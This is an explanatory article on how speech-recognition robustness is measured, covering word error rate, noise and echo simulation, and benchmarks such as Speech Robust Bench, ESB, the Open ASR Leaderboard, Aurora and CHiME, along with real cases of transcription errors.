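# Robustness benchmarks for automatic speech recognition, and how they compare with ImageNet-C

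## What does it mean for a speech recogniser to be robust?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that converts recorded speech into text, which people use to dictate messages, caption videos, search by voice and write up medical notes. It has been very accurate on clean recordings for years. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) cite a 2020 system that got 1.4% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard test set of read audiobooks. They also warn that a system with such a score can do badly on other speech. Street noise, an echoing room, an unfamiliar accent or a cheap microphone may be enough to cause this.

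Robustness is how well a system keeps its accuracy when its input differs from the clean or familiar case. One way to measure it is to alter clean recordings in known ways and by known amounts, then count the extra errors. Each alteration is called a perturbation. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) combines 114 perturbations into one test for ASR, modelled partly on ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark for image classifiers.

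### From sound to text

A recogniser converts a waveform into a string of words. The waveform is a list of air pressure measurements from the microphone, often 16,000 per second. In current systems, a neural network called the encoder first turns the waveform into a shorter sequence of vectors, each covering a few hundredths of a second. That sequence is still much longer than the text, and nobody has marked which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. Shah and colleagues compare models from three families, which handle this mismatch differently.

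Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models, such as the Wav2Vec 2.0 models, consist of an encoder and little else. At every time step the model outputs a letter or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so that "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat".

Recurrent neural network transducers (RNN-T) add a second network that takes in the text produced so far, so each new symbol depends on the earlier symbols as well as on the sound. They run from left to right and can transcribe while the speaker is still talking. Some versions of Nvidia's Parakeet are of this type.

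Sequence-to-sequence models, such as OpenAI's Whisper and Nvidia's Canary, pair the encoder with a decoder that generates the transcript piece by piece. At each step, the decoder can use the whole audio segment and its own earlier output. This design does little to tie the length of the transcript to the length of the audio, and the model can produce fluent words that nobody spoke.

### Counting the errors

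The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's output with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of one-word edits that separate them. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

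Suppose a speaker says "please turn the kitchen lights off at nine" and the system makes three mistakes:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | please | turn | the | kitchen | lights | off | at | – | nine |
| **Output** | please | turn | – | kitchen | lights | of | at | about | nine |
| **Edit** | | | deletion | | | substitution | | insertion | |

Three edits over eight reference words give a WER of 37.5%.

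Because N counts only the words in the reference, insertions can raise WER without limit. If someone says "call home" and the output is "call her at home in the morning", both spoken words are correct, but five insertions over two words give a WER of 250%. Real systems can also have WERs above 200%. Shah and colleagues found that Canary's WER was 205 percentage points higher on accented Spanish than on clean Spanish audiobooks. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed N, since each uses up a reference word, so Canary must have inserted, on average, more than one extra word for every word spoken.

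The error count also depends on scoring conventions. Scorers usually ignore capitals and final punctuation, as Aksënova and colleagues explain, but numbers can be written in more than one way. If the reference is "set an alarm for seven thirty" and the output is "set an alarm for 7:30", the output has one substitution and one deletion, a WER of 33%, unless the scorer first converts both to the same written form.

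A more serious weakness is that WER gives every word the same weight. Aksënova and colleagues imagine a voicemail system with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong. Almost anyone would prefer a system with a WER of 3.5% that gets the numbers right. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes a real example from a federal court in Michigan. An AI-generated transcript of a post-arrest interview had the suspect saying "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and found that he had clearly asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" One wrong word in eight, a WER of 12.5%, turned a question into something much closer to a request for a lawyer.

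Substitutions of this kind are common. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a linguistic evaluation of ASR for police use, the overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. The researchers also recorded whether each wrong word made sense in its context. A person checking the transcript may miss a wrong word that does.

### Noise and echo

Engineers grade noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). It compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared sample values, and puts the result on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

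$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise and about 32 times its amplitude. At 10 dB it has ten times the power and about three times the amplitude. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below zero the noise is stronger. Each 10 dB drop multiplies the noise power by ten. In Speech Robust Bench's table of severity levels, the ratio falls from 30 dB to 20, 10 and then 0 dB, so the hardest condition has 1,000 times as much noise power as the mildest.

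To make a noisy test recording, Shah and colleagues pick a noise clip at random, cut or repeat it to match the length of the speech, scale it and add it to the speech. The scaling follows from the formula. For a target of T decibels, the program multiplies every noise sample by

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}} \cdot 10^{T/10}}}$$

If the two clips start out equally strong and the target is 20 dB, g is 0.1.

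SNR is an average over the recording, so a slammed door that drowns out one word and leaves the rest clear can give the same SNR as a steady hum. SNR also doesn't distinguish a hum from another voice, whose words the recogniser may transcribe. *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes a police encounter in Heber City, Utah, where the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing at the scene. In January 2026, transcription software picked up the film's dialogue, and the AI-drafted report stated that the officer had turned into a frog.

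Reverberation makes speech interfere with itself. The microphone picks up the direct sound, then repeated weaker copies reflected off the walls, floor and ceiling. Speaking louder does not help, because the copies grow louder too.

A room impulse response is a recording or simulation of how a room echoes a single click. It is all that a program needs to place a clean recording in that room. Each sample of digital speech acts like a tiny click of a certain height. The program replaces each sample with a copy of the room's response, scaled to that height, and adds up the overlapping copies. The name of this operation is convolution. With x for the clean speech, h for the impulse response and y for the reverberant result,

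$$y(t) = \sum_{k} h(k)\, x(t-k)$$

Reverberation is usually measured by RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power, after its source stops. Sabine's formula estimates RT60 as 0.161 × V / A, where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and A is its surface area in square metres multiplied by the fraction of sound that the surfaces absorb. A room of 5 by 4 by 3 metres whose surfaces absorb a tenth of the sound that strikes them has an RT60 of about 1.0 second. Adding carpet and curtains that raise the fraction to 0.35 reduces RT60 to about 0.3 seconds. Shah and colleagues used the same formula to grade their simulated rooms into four levels of severity, with average RT60s of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds. People speak perhaps four or five syllables a second, so when RT60 is one second, each syllable is still fading while the next four arrive.

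### Average case, worst case and unfamiliar data

Whether a recogniser is robust depends on which of several questions one asks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, separated two of them for image classifiers. Let f be a classifier, x an input, y its correct label and D the distribution from which the test examples come. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Now let C be a set of corruptions, their word for perturbations such as blur or fog, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

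$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Robustness here means the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted test inputs, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so a benchmark has to use a chosen list of corruptions instead, and its average depends on which corruptions are on the list.

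Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a small change that an opponent adds to the input, and b is a limit on its size. The formula gives the accuracy that remains after the opponent has found the most damaging change within that limit. As written, the formula applies the same δ to every input. Many attacks compute a separate δ for each input, which is a harsher test. Speech Robust Bench includes both types.

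Both definitions apply to speech if WER replaces the probability of a correct answer, since a transcript is seldom simply right or wrong. The opponent then tries to raise the WER. Shah and colleagues use SNR to limit the opponent's perturbation, with limits from 40 dB down to 10 dB.

A speech recogniser that performs well on average can still perform badly in the worst case. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the Wav2Vec models were mediocre under ordinary perturbations but withstood attacks tailored to each recording better than Whisper, Canary and Parakeet did. Speech researchers have mostly worked on the average case. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who wrote when image research concentrated on adversarial attacks, attributed this to street noise, background chatter and wind, which were everywhere and still unsolved problems.

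Natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises from how the data were collected, not from altering the recordings. Neither formula covers it, because the quantity of interest is accuracy on a new distribution D′, with no c or δ. For a recogniser trained on audiobooks and used in a call centre, the speakers, topics, microphones and habits of speech all change at once. Good results on one collection are weak evidence about another. Aksënova and colleagues cite 2020 work by Likhomanenko and colleagues, who found that no single public test set was enough to show how a system would do on other public sets or on real-world audio.

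Added noise and natural shift are harder to separate than the formulas imply, because people in noisy places change the way they speak (the Lombard effect). Aksënova and colleagues note that adding noise to a quiet recording does not reproduce this change.

### False alarms from police radio

CrimeRadar is a phone app that applies speech recognition to police and emergency radio and publishes summaries. On 10 April 2026 it falsely reported a shooting at Mt. Vernon Elementary School in Missouri. The company explained in *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School* (Lawrence County Sheriff's Office, 2026) that its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". That is one substitution and two deletions in four words, a WER of 75% on the phrase, but it would barely change the average over a morning of radio traffic. Audacy's *AI system erroneously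 sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* describes a panic among parents at the school, which has around 320 pupils.

The company did not describe the quality of the Missouri audio, but Hoffman (2026), in *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps*, describes the recording behind an earlier error by the same app. In late 2025 the app published a false report for Bend, Oregon. An officer was attending a charity event called "Shop with a Cop" in nearby Redmond, and the app turned the name into "shot with the cop". Hoffman calls the recording murky but clear enough for a listener to work out the phrase. Police in Oregon later warned the public about such apps, according to Futurism's *Radio Slop*.

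Murky sound may be only part of the explanation. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Athol Daily News that muddled transmissions, dispatchers' coded language and a shortage of dispatch recordings to train on all make recognition harder. The Bend recording contains both a perturbation (the muddled sound) and a natural shift (the unfamiliar vocabulary), and we can't tell from the mistaken transcript alone how much each contributed.

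## Why is testing on real-world recordings not enough?

Testing a recogniser on real-world recordings gives a fair estimate of its average accuracy if the recordings resemble the speech it will be used on, but it is much less useful for finding out why the recogniser makes mistakes. The police recording from Bend was murky and also contained unfamiliar vocabulary. Most collections of real speech also combine several difficulties, and nobody has labelled which recordings have which.

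Common Voice is a large set of real-world recordings run by Mozilla, to which anyone can contribute by reading sentences aloud. Shah and colleagues point out that the recordings contain noise from cheap microphones, background noise and mispronunciations by non-native speakers, and that nobody controls these or fully knows what they are. If a recogniser does badly on Common Voice, its developers can't tell from the score whether it needs noisier training data, a wider range of speakers or something else.

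### Two faults, one average

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that half the words in a test set come from clean recordings, a quarter from noisy ones and a quarter from speakers with an unfamiliar accent. Two systems have these word error rates:

| | Clean (half) | Noisy (quarter) | Accented (quarter) | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 8% | 56% | 8% | 20% |
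| **System B** | 8% | 8% | 56% | 20% |

For system A, the total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 56 + 0.25 × 8 = 20. For system B, the last two terms are swapped, so the total is also 20. A reader who sees only the final column can't work out the three separate values behind it.

The two systems need different fixes. A noise filter that brought the error rate on noisy speech down to 8% would cut system A's average from 20% to 8% and leave system B's unchanged. The systems also suit different buyers. A call centre with clear lines and callers who have this accent would get an error rate of 8% from A and 56% from B.

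Separate scores for each condition would settle the matter, but only because the invented recordings came with labels.

### From audiobooks to telephone calls

*Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how far a good score on one dataset carries over to others. (Aksënova and colleagues cite its 2020 version.) The researchers trained one CTC architecture with 270 million parameters separately on each of five public English datasets: newspaper text read aloud, TED talks, Common Voice, LibriSpeech audiobooks, and telephone conversations from Switchboard and Fisher. They then trained the same architecture on all five together and ran every model on every test set. The table shows some of the resulting WERs, measured without a separate language model.

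| Training data | LibriSpeech (clean) | Switchboard | Common Voice | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LibriSpeech** | 2.7% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 13.0% |
| **Switchboard and Fisher** | 14.4% | 6.9% | 50.7% | 12.4% |
| **Common Voice** | 36.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| **TED talks** | 12.4% | 23.6% | 36.7% | 7.9% |
| **All five** | 2.5% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 5.7% |

The LibriSpeech model got 2.7% of the words wrong on its home test set and 27.6% on Switchboard. The architecture can handle this kind of speech, since the joint model got only 5.8% of the words wrong on Switchboard and did better than the telephone specialist. But Switchboard differs from LibriSpeech in several ways at once. Its callers speak spontaneously, to each other, over a telephone line that removes the upper half of the frequencies in LibriSpeech, and the speakers and subjects are different too. The table doesn't show how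 much each difference contributed to the 25-point increase.

Likhomanenko and colleagues also tested the models on an in-house collection of social media videos, sorted into clean, noisy and extreme. On the noisy videos, the LibriSpeech model had a WER of 37.6% and the joint model 22.4%. A model trained on 5,000 hours of such videos reached 19.1%, so training on the combined public data had closed most of the gap. Further training on one hour of the videos closed nearly all of the rest. The researchers concluded that average WER over enough public test sets is a good proxy for performance on noisy real-world audio.

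The two models with the worst averages on the public test sets were also the worst on the noisy videos, and the two joint models were the best on both. But the LibriSpeech model, which had the third-best public average of the seven models, came fifth on the noisy videos. How well public results predicted results on the videos also depended on the test set. Used alone, TED talks accounted for about 90% of the variation between models, and Common Voice for about 20%. The researchers tested only a few models, all of one architecture, and called for a larger study before anyone relied on such figures.

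A further experiment shows what an average over public sets can miss. The researchers trained the joint model further on altered recordings, adding a random noise clip with a probability of 0.4, at a signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 40 dB, and reverberation with a probability of 0.2. They then tested it on CHiME-6, which consists of conversations in people's homes recorded by distant microphones. WER on the evaluation set fell from 56.9% to 51.7%, close to the 51.3% of the official baseline system, which was trained on CHiME-6 itself. On the noisy videos, WER fell from 22.4% to 21.5%.

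With the same change, the average across the five public test sets rose from 6.6% to 6.8%. A developer choosing between the two models by that average would have picked the one that does worse in a noisy kitchen.

### ESB and the Open ASR Leaderboard

Likhomanenko and colleagues advised researchers to report results on several public datasets, but Shah and colleagues complain that developers have chosen different ones, which makes their results hard to compare. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022) set a common list in *ESB*, the End-to-end Speech Benchmark. It has eight English datasets: LibriSpeech, Common Voice, TED talks, speeches in the European Parliament (VoxPopuli), a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube (GigaSpeech), two collections of company earnings calls (SPGISpeech and Earnings-22) and recorded meetings (AMI). Telephone calls and a noisy version of read news are optional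 and don't affect the main score, because researchers have to pay for them.

Under the rules, a team may train on each dataset, but it must use the same architecture and procedure for all of them, with no filter or clean-up step that suits only one. It receives the test audio without transcripts and uploads its output for scoring. The final score is the plain average of the eight error rates because, Gandhi and colleagues say, they had no fair way to decide which dataset should count for more.

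ESB also counts errors in punctuation and capital letters. It treats a comma as a separate word, so a missing comma is a deletion, and a wrong capital is a substitution. The researchers' fine-tuned version of Whisper had a word error rate of 10.6% under the full rules and 7.4% after they standardised the text.

The ESB paper reports that LibriSpeech results do not correlate with the overall ESB score. But in its own figures, the correlation between the clean LibriSpeech test and that score is about 0.7, though this is based on only five systems. The larger problem is that LibriSpeech barely separates the systems. Their error rates ranged from 2.0% to 2.9% on LibriSpeech, compared with 14.5% to 33.1% on the AMI meetings.

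The researchers ran into the confounding problem when they tried to explain why some datasets were harder than others. Common Voice consists of read speech, which is usually easy, yet even the best system got 14.8% of it wrong. They thought this was probably due to the variety of speakers, accents and recording quality. They gave three reasons for the difficulty of the noisy news recordings: the noise, the formatting of the transcripts and the small amount of training data. All of these explanations are plausible, but the scores aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

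The Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face opened in September 2023, is now the best-known public comparison of this kind. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, with figures updated to 27 March 2026. By then, the leaderboard covered 86 models from 26 organisations. It has separate rankings for short English recordings, English recordings longer than 30 seconds, and five other European languages. The short English ranking uses all the ESB datasets except Common Voice.

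To enter a model, a developer submits the evaluation scripts with the results, and the maintainers check the scripts on their own machines. Unlike in ESB, a program standardises the text and drops filler words such as "um" before scoring. The maintainers rank models by average WER and list transcription speed in a separate column. As in ESB, the average depends on the mixture of datasets. Two of the seven English collections consist of financial calls and meetings, so a model that handles financial language well has an advantage that most users won't notice.

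At the end of March 2026, Cohere's Transcribe led the ranking for short English recordings with an average WER of 5.42%, followed by Zoom's Scribe v1 (5.47%) and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B (5.52%). The tenth model had 6.05%. Newer models have since scored lower, including IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B at 5.33%. These gaps are small, and the order depends on the kind of recording. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was seventh on short English recordings but first on long ones, with a WER of 7.32% against 9.73% for Cohere's model. The order also changes under controlled perturbations. Shah and colleagues found that Whisper was more robust to them than the newer Canary.

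Other organisations publish rankings based on other recordings. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, first on its index with a WER of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Cohere's WER of 5.42% comes from different audio, so the two figures don't show which model is better.

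*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, criticised the Open ASR Leaderboard early on for using datasets with mostly North American and British accents. The maintainers have since widened the range, adding Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes new Indian English and Hindi sets with 4,888 speakers, meant to reveal differences that an overall WER can hide.

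In May 2026 the maintainers also added 11 private English test sets, because developers can tune a model to public ones. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the default ranking still uses only the public data. For the private sets, the maintainers publish averages over groups, such as scripted speech, conversation, American accents and non-American accents. They withhold the score on each separate set so that nobody can tune a model to one accent or one supplier. As a result, developers also lack the detail they would need to diagnose a model's weaknesses.

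Comparing the groups can also mislead. Three of the five American sets are conversational, but only two of the six non-American sets are. A model that gets 4% of words wrong in scripted speech and 12% in conversation, whatever the accent, would average 8.8% on the American sets and 6.7% on the non-American ones. A reader might conclude that the model has trouble with American accents, when the gap comes entirely from the larger share of conversational sets in the American group.

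The most recent addition scores whether transcripts preserve specific values, such as phone numbers, file paths and options for computer commands, rather than overall WER. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) announced it on 2 December in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*. It contains 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 marked values. Whisper Large v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both got about 10% of the words wrong, but a language model judged that 87.3% of the marked values could be recovered from Whisper's transcripts and 78.8% from Parakeet's. The two systems had nearly the same average error rate but different faults, and finding this difference took more than 1,000 annotations.

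### What simulation leaves out

Real recordings are still necessary because they contain things that nobody can convincingly add to a clean recording. In conversation, people hesitate, start again, run words together and interrupt each other. A program can overlay recordings of two audiobook readers, but the readers won't respond to each other. Simply changing the pitch or speed of a recording also can't give a speaker from Texas a Glasgow accent.

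These things affect accuracy. In the ESB results, five of the seven hardest test sets contained spontaneous speech, and the two easiest were both from LibriSpeech. Shah and colleagues use real recordings for accents, meetings and dinner parties in their benchmark, and they grant that natural datasets may accurately reflect average performance in the real world.

Error rates can be much higher on spontaneous speech than on read sentences. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected spontaneous speech from YouTube and compared the results with those on two older datasets of read sentences, FLEURS and Common Voice. In Indonesian, Whisper had a WER of 6.2% on FLEURS, 8.1% on Common Voice and 27.4% on the YouTube speech. Google's Chirp 3 had 3.4%, 5.5% and 20.0%. A company that planned to caption Indonesian videos would get a much better idea of its error rate from the YouTube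 set than from the other two.

Even so, the estimate covers only the kind of recording the collectors kept. Tu and colleagues left out videos in which noise, music or overlapping voices made most of the speech unintelligible. That is sensible, since no one could have transcribed them reliably, but users may still give such videos to a recogniser.

### Accents with labels

Labelling recordings by condition can partly show why a system fails. Hume AI's *RW-Voice EQ ASR*, another public ranking, has separate datasets for accents, emotional speech, background audio and dialogue. GigaSpeechBench covers accents in more detail, with ten hours of English speech for each of six accents. Tu and colleagues tested 15 systems on these accents. The table gives the WERs of three of these systems, the lowest WER any system reached, and the unweighted mean of each system's six results.

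| | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft Azure** | 17.4% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 28.2% | 14.3% | 21.2% |
| **Gemini 3.0 Flash** | 20.6% | 8.3% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 34.4% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| **Whisper Large v3** | 17.3% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| **Lowest of 15 systems** | 13.0% | 7.0% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 23.7% | 12.4% | |

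Azure and Gemini closely resemble systems A and B from the invented example. Their mean error rates differ by only 0.2 points, but Azure's error rate was about four times Gemini's on Indian English and lower than Gemini's on all five other accents. With separate results for each accent, Microsoft's engineers would know where to look first, and a company with many Indian callers would know to avoid Azure.

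It is harder to tell how much an accent raises WER. Scottish English had the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems, and even the best of them got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. The accent may be the cause, but the recordings also contain background noise, distant microphones and some overlapping speech. Each accent comes from its own set of videos, so these problems may be worse in the Scottish ones. Tu and colleagues describe substantial gaps between standard and accented English, but their accent results include no standard English from the same kind of source, which is needed to measure such a gap.

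Comparisons between systems are more reliable, because every system received the same audio. If the Indian recordings were unusually noisy, Gemini and Whisper received that noise too. Azure therefore has some weakness that the other two don't. Difficulty with Indian pronunciation is the obvious explanation, but the cause could be something else these videos share, such as their subjects or microphones. To find out, a tester would need pairs of recordings that differ in only one respect, such as the same speaker reading the same sentences into a good microphone and a bad one.

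## How did speech researchers test for noise before ImageNet-C?

Speech researchers had recordings of this kind by the early 1990s. For the Wall Street Journal corpus, speakers read newspaper text into two microphones at once, a headset microphone close to the mouth and another, such as a desk microphone or speakerphone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built tests on this material, including two from 1994 that *Performance Analysis of Advanced Front Ends on the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluation* (Parihar, 2003) describes. In the first, ten other microphones replaced the headset. Carnegie Mellon University's recogniser, the only entrant, got 6.7% of the words wrong with the headset and 12.4% with the other microphones. Software that corrected for the change of microphone lowered the 12.4% to 9.7%.

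In the second test, the organisers added car noise to headset recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 22, 16 and 10 dB. At 10 dB, the WER of Cambridge University's recogniser rose from 7.2% to 84.7%, and its noise compensation reduced it to 19.8%. The best of the three entrants, from the research institute SRI, had a WER of 12.2% with compensation.

ImageNet-C used this basic design 25 years later, applying known alterations to the same test data at several strengths. But DARPA used only one kind of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge two broader precedents, noisy speech datasets from 2000 and 2007. The first, Aurora-2, by Günter Hirsch and David Pearce, became a standard test of noise robustness.

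### Aurora-2

Aurora was a working group of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It wanted mobile phones to do the first step of speech recognition. Software on the phone, called the front end, would turn the sound into a short list of numbers about every hundredth of a second and send them to a server, which would identify the words. Because different companies made the phones and servers, ETSI needed a fair way to choose a common front end.

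Aurora-2 came with fixed training data and a fixed recogniser. *Evaluation of SPLICE* (Droppo and Deng, 2002) explains that any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the front end.

The speech comes from NIST's *Studio Quality Speaker-Independent Connected-Digit Corpus (TIDIGITS)* (1991), in which 326 people read out strings of digits. The vocabulary has eleven words, because speakers said both "zero" and "oh". Hirsch and Pearce reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples per second, filtered them to imitate a mobile phone and added eight kinds of noise. The test set includes recordings without added noise and recordings at SNRs of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB.

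Developers train the recogniser twice, once on a clean set of 8,440 recordings and once on a multi-condition set. The multi-condition set divides the same recordings into 20 groups of 422, as *Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection* (2022) describes. Each group combines one of four noises (a suburban train, a crowd of voices, a car and an exhibition hall) with one of five levels: no added noise, 20, 15, 10 or 5 dB. The 0 and −5 dB levels occur only in the test.

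There are three test sets. Set A contains the four noises from the multi-condition training set. Set B contains four others: a restaurant, a street, an airport and a train station. Set C contains only the suburban train and street noises, but its speech goes through a different telephone filter. This changes the channel, which is how the equipment between speaker and recogniser strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.

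Parihar gives the word error rates for ETSI's first standard front end. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Training data | Set A (noises used in training) | Set B (other noises) | Set C (changed channel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 39.9% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| **Multi-condition** | 12.2% | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| **Errors removed by noisy training** | 69% | 68% | 52% |

The best systems of the time got about 0.2% of the words wrong on the original studio recordings, so even the multi-condition results were poor.

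After multi-condition training, the WER was two points higher on set B than on set A, probably because the noises in set B are harder rather than because they were unfamiliar. The recogniser trained on clean speech also did worse on set B, and unfamiliarity can't explain that gap, because its training included none of the eight noises. Noisy training removed almost the same share of errors on both sets, so nearly all of its benefit carried over to the new noises. Those noises may not have been very new, since restaurant noise includes voices and street noise includes cars, as the training noises did.

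Training on noisy speech helped less when the channel was new. Set C was the easiest of the three for the recogniser trained on clean speech and the hardest for the one trained on noisy speech. Its two noises are unlikely to be the reason, because one comes from set A and the other from set B, and noisy training had helped about equally on those.

Researchers could not have learned any of this from the first release of the database. The second release added the unfamiliar noises, the changed channel and the clean training set, according to ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), an entry in a catalogue of language resources.

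A good score on set A alone might mean only that the recogniser was trained on those four noises. Hendrycks and Dietterich later discouraged training on ImageNet-C's test corruptions for the same reason. Aurora-2 instead let developers train on half of the noises and measured how much their recognisers improved on the rest, which was useful for judging new training methods. In *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, Droppo and Acero used Aurora-2 to study discriminative training, which teaches a system to favour the correct transcript over its competitors. They warned that such methods tend to excel when test data resemble the training data and to do much worse otherwise.

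### Larger vocabularies and real microphones

The group's next two databases each corrected a different weakness of Aurora-2. Aurora-3 still had a small vocabulary, but it replaced artificial mixtures of speech and noise with real recordings from moving cars, in Finnish, Italian, Spanish, German and Danish. In its hardest condition, researchers trained the recogniser on speech from a microphone close to the mouth and tested it on speech from a hands-free one.

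Aurora-4 went back to artificial noise but used the Wall Street Journal sentences, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) describes the design. The test set has 330 sentences read by eight speakers, and it comes in 14 versions. Seven versions use real recordings from a headset microphone, and seven use real recordings from a second microphone. In each group of seven, one version has no added noise and the other six each have a different noise. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) explains that researchers usually sort the versions into four groups: clean, noisy, clean with the second microphone, and noisy with the second microphone. This lets them measure the effects of noise and microphone separately and together.

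In exchange, Aurora-4 lost two good features of Aurora-2. The same six noises appear in the multi-condition training set and the test set, so the benchmark does not test systems on unfamiliar noise. Each noisy test recording also has a random SNR between 5 and 15 dB, and each noise gets only one score, at an average of 10 dB, so the scores do not show how quickly a system deteriorates as the noise grows.

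ETSI used Aurora-4 to compare two new front ends, one from Motorola, France Telecom and Alcatel and the other from Qualcomm and two research groups. The better one still had an average WER of 34.5%, about 2.3 times its WER on clean headset speech. Parihar also found that the fixed recogniser had affected the comparison. The Motorola group's front end made 9.6% fewer errors than the other with the standard settings, and 15.8% fewer when he tuned the recogniser separately for each front end.

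The earlier databases did not cover echo. ISLRN's *AURORA-5* (2014) notes that they had concentrated on added noise and telephone frequencies, and describes a later database for hands-free speech in noisy rooms. The REVERB challenge of 2013 and 2014 dealt specifically with reverberation, using both simulated echo and sentences read aloud in a real meeting room.

### CHiME

The CHiME project (Computational Hearing in Multisource Environments) began with an objection to how Aurora mixed noise with speech. Aurora-2 adds the same noise recording at every signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so a busy cafeteria can end up 20 dB quieter than the speaker's voice. Christensen, Barker and colleagues say in *The CHiME corpus* that this would never happen in a real cafeteria. They wanted to control the SNR while keeping every sound at its natural loudness.

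To test speech recognition in household noise, researchers put a dummy head with a microphone in each ear in the lounge and kitchen of an English family's house. They recorded about 40 hours of sound from two adults, two children, a television, household appliances and gerbils. They also measured the rooms' impulse responses by playing a rising tone through an artificial mouth. They then convolved clean recordings of short commands with the lounge's impulse response, so that the commands sounded as if they were spoken two metres in front of the dummy, and adjusted the volume to match a live speaker at that spot. A program searched the background recordings for a stretch that was already loud or quiet enough to give the signal-to-noise ratio they wanted, between −6 and 18 dB.

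The results sound natural, but the kind of noise can change along with its level. The background might be a shouting child at −6 dB and a distant washing machine at 18 dB, so either difference could explain why a recogniser does worse at −6 dB. Aurora-2's mixtures are less realistic, but they let researchers test the two separately.

Neither method reproduces the Lombard effect. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their speakers had sat in a quiet booth.

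The CHiME-3 challenge dealt with this by including real recordings. Twelve Americans read Wall Street Journal sentences into a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. *A study of speech distortion conditions in real scenarios* (Ribas, Vincent and Calvo, 2016) analysed 4,560 of these recordings and found that speech grew about 0.69 dB louder for every extra decibel of noise. At that rate, 10 dB more noise lowers the SNR by about 3 dB, whereas it lowers the SNR by 10 dB when a program adds the noise to a finished recording.

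Ribas and colleagues also objected that many simulated tests use noise without echo or echo without noise, although real rooms have both. Many also use only a few fixed noise levels, and a system that learns from examples may adapt too closely to those levels. Ribas and colleagues did not consider real recordings automatically better, because people often make them in places unlike those where the system will be used.

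Later CHiME challenges replaced read sentences with real conversations at home, and Shah and colleagues included one of them, CHiME-6, in Speech Robust Bench. Likhomanenko and colleagues report that the best single model in the 2020 CHiME-6 challenge got 38.6% of the words wrong. As with other real-world recordings, the error rate doesn't show which difficulty caused the errors.

### The loss of a common yardstick

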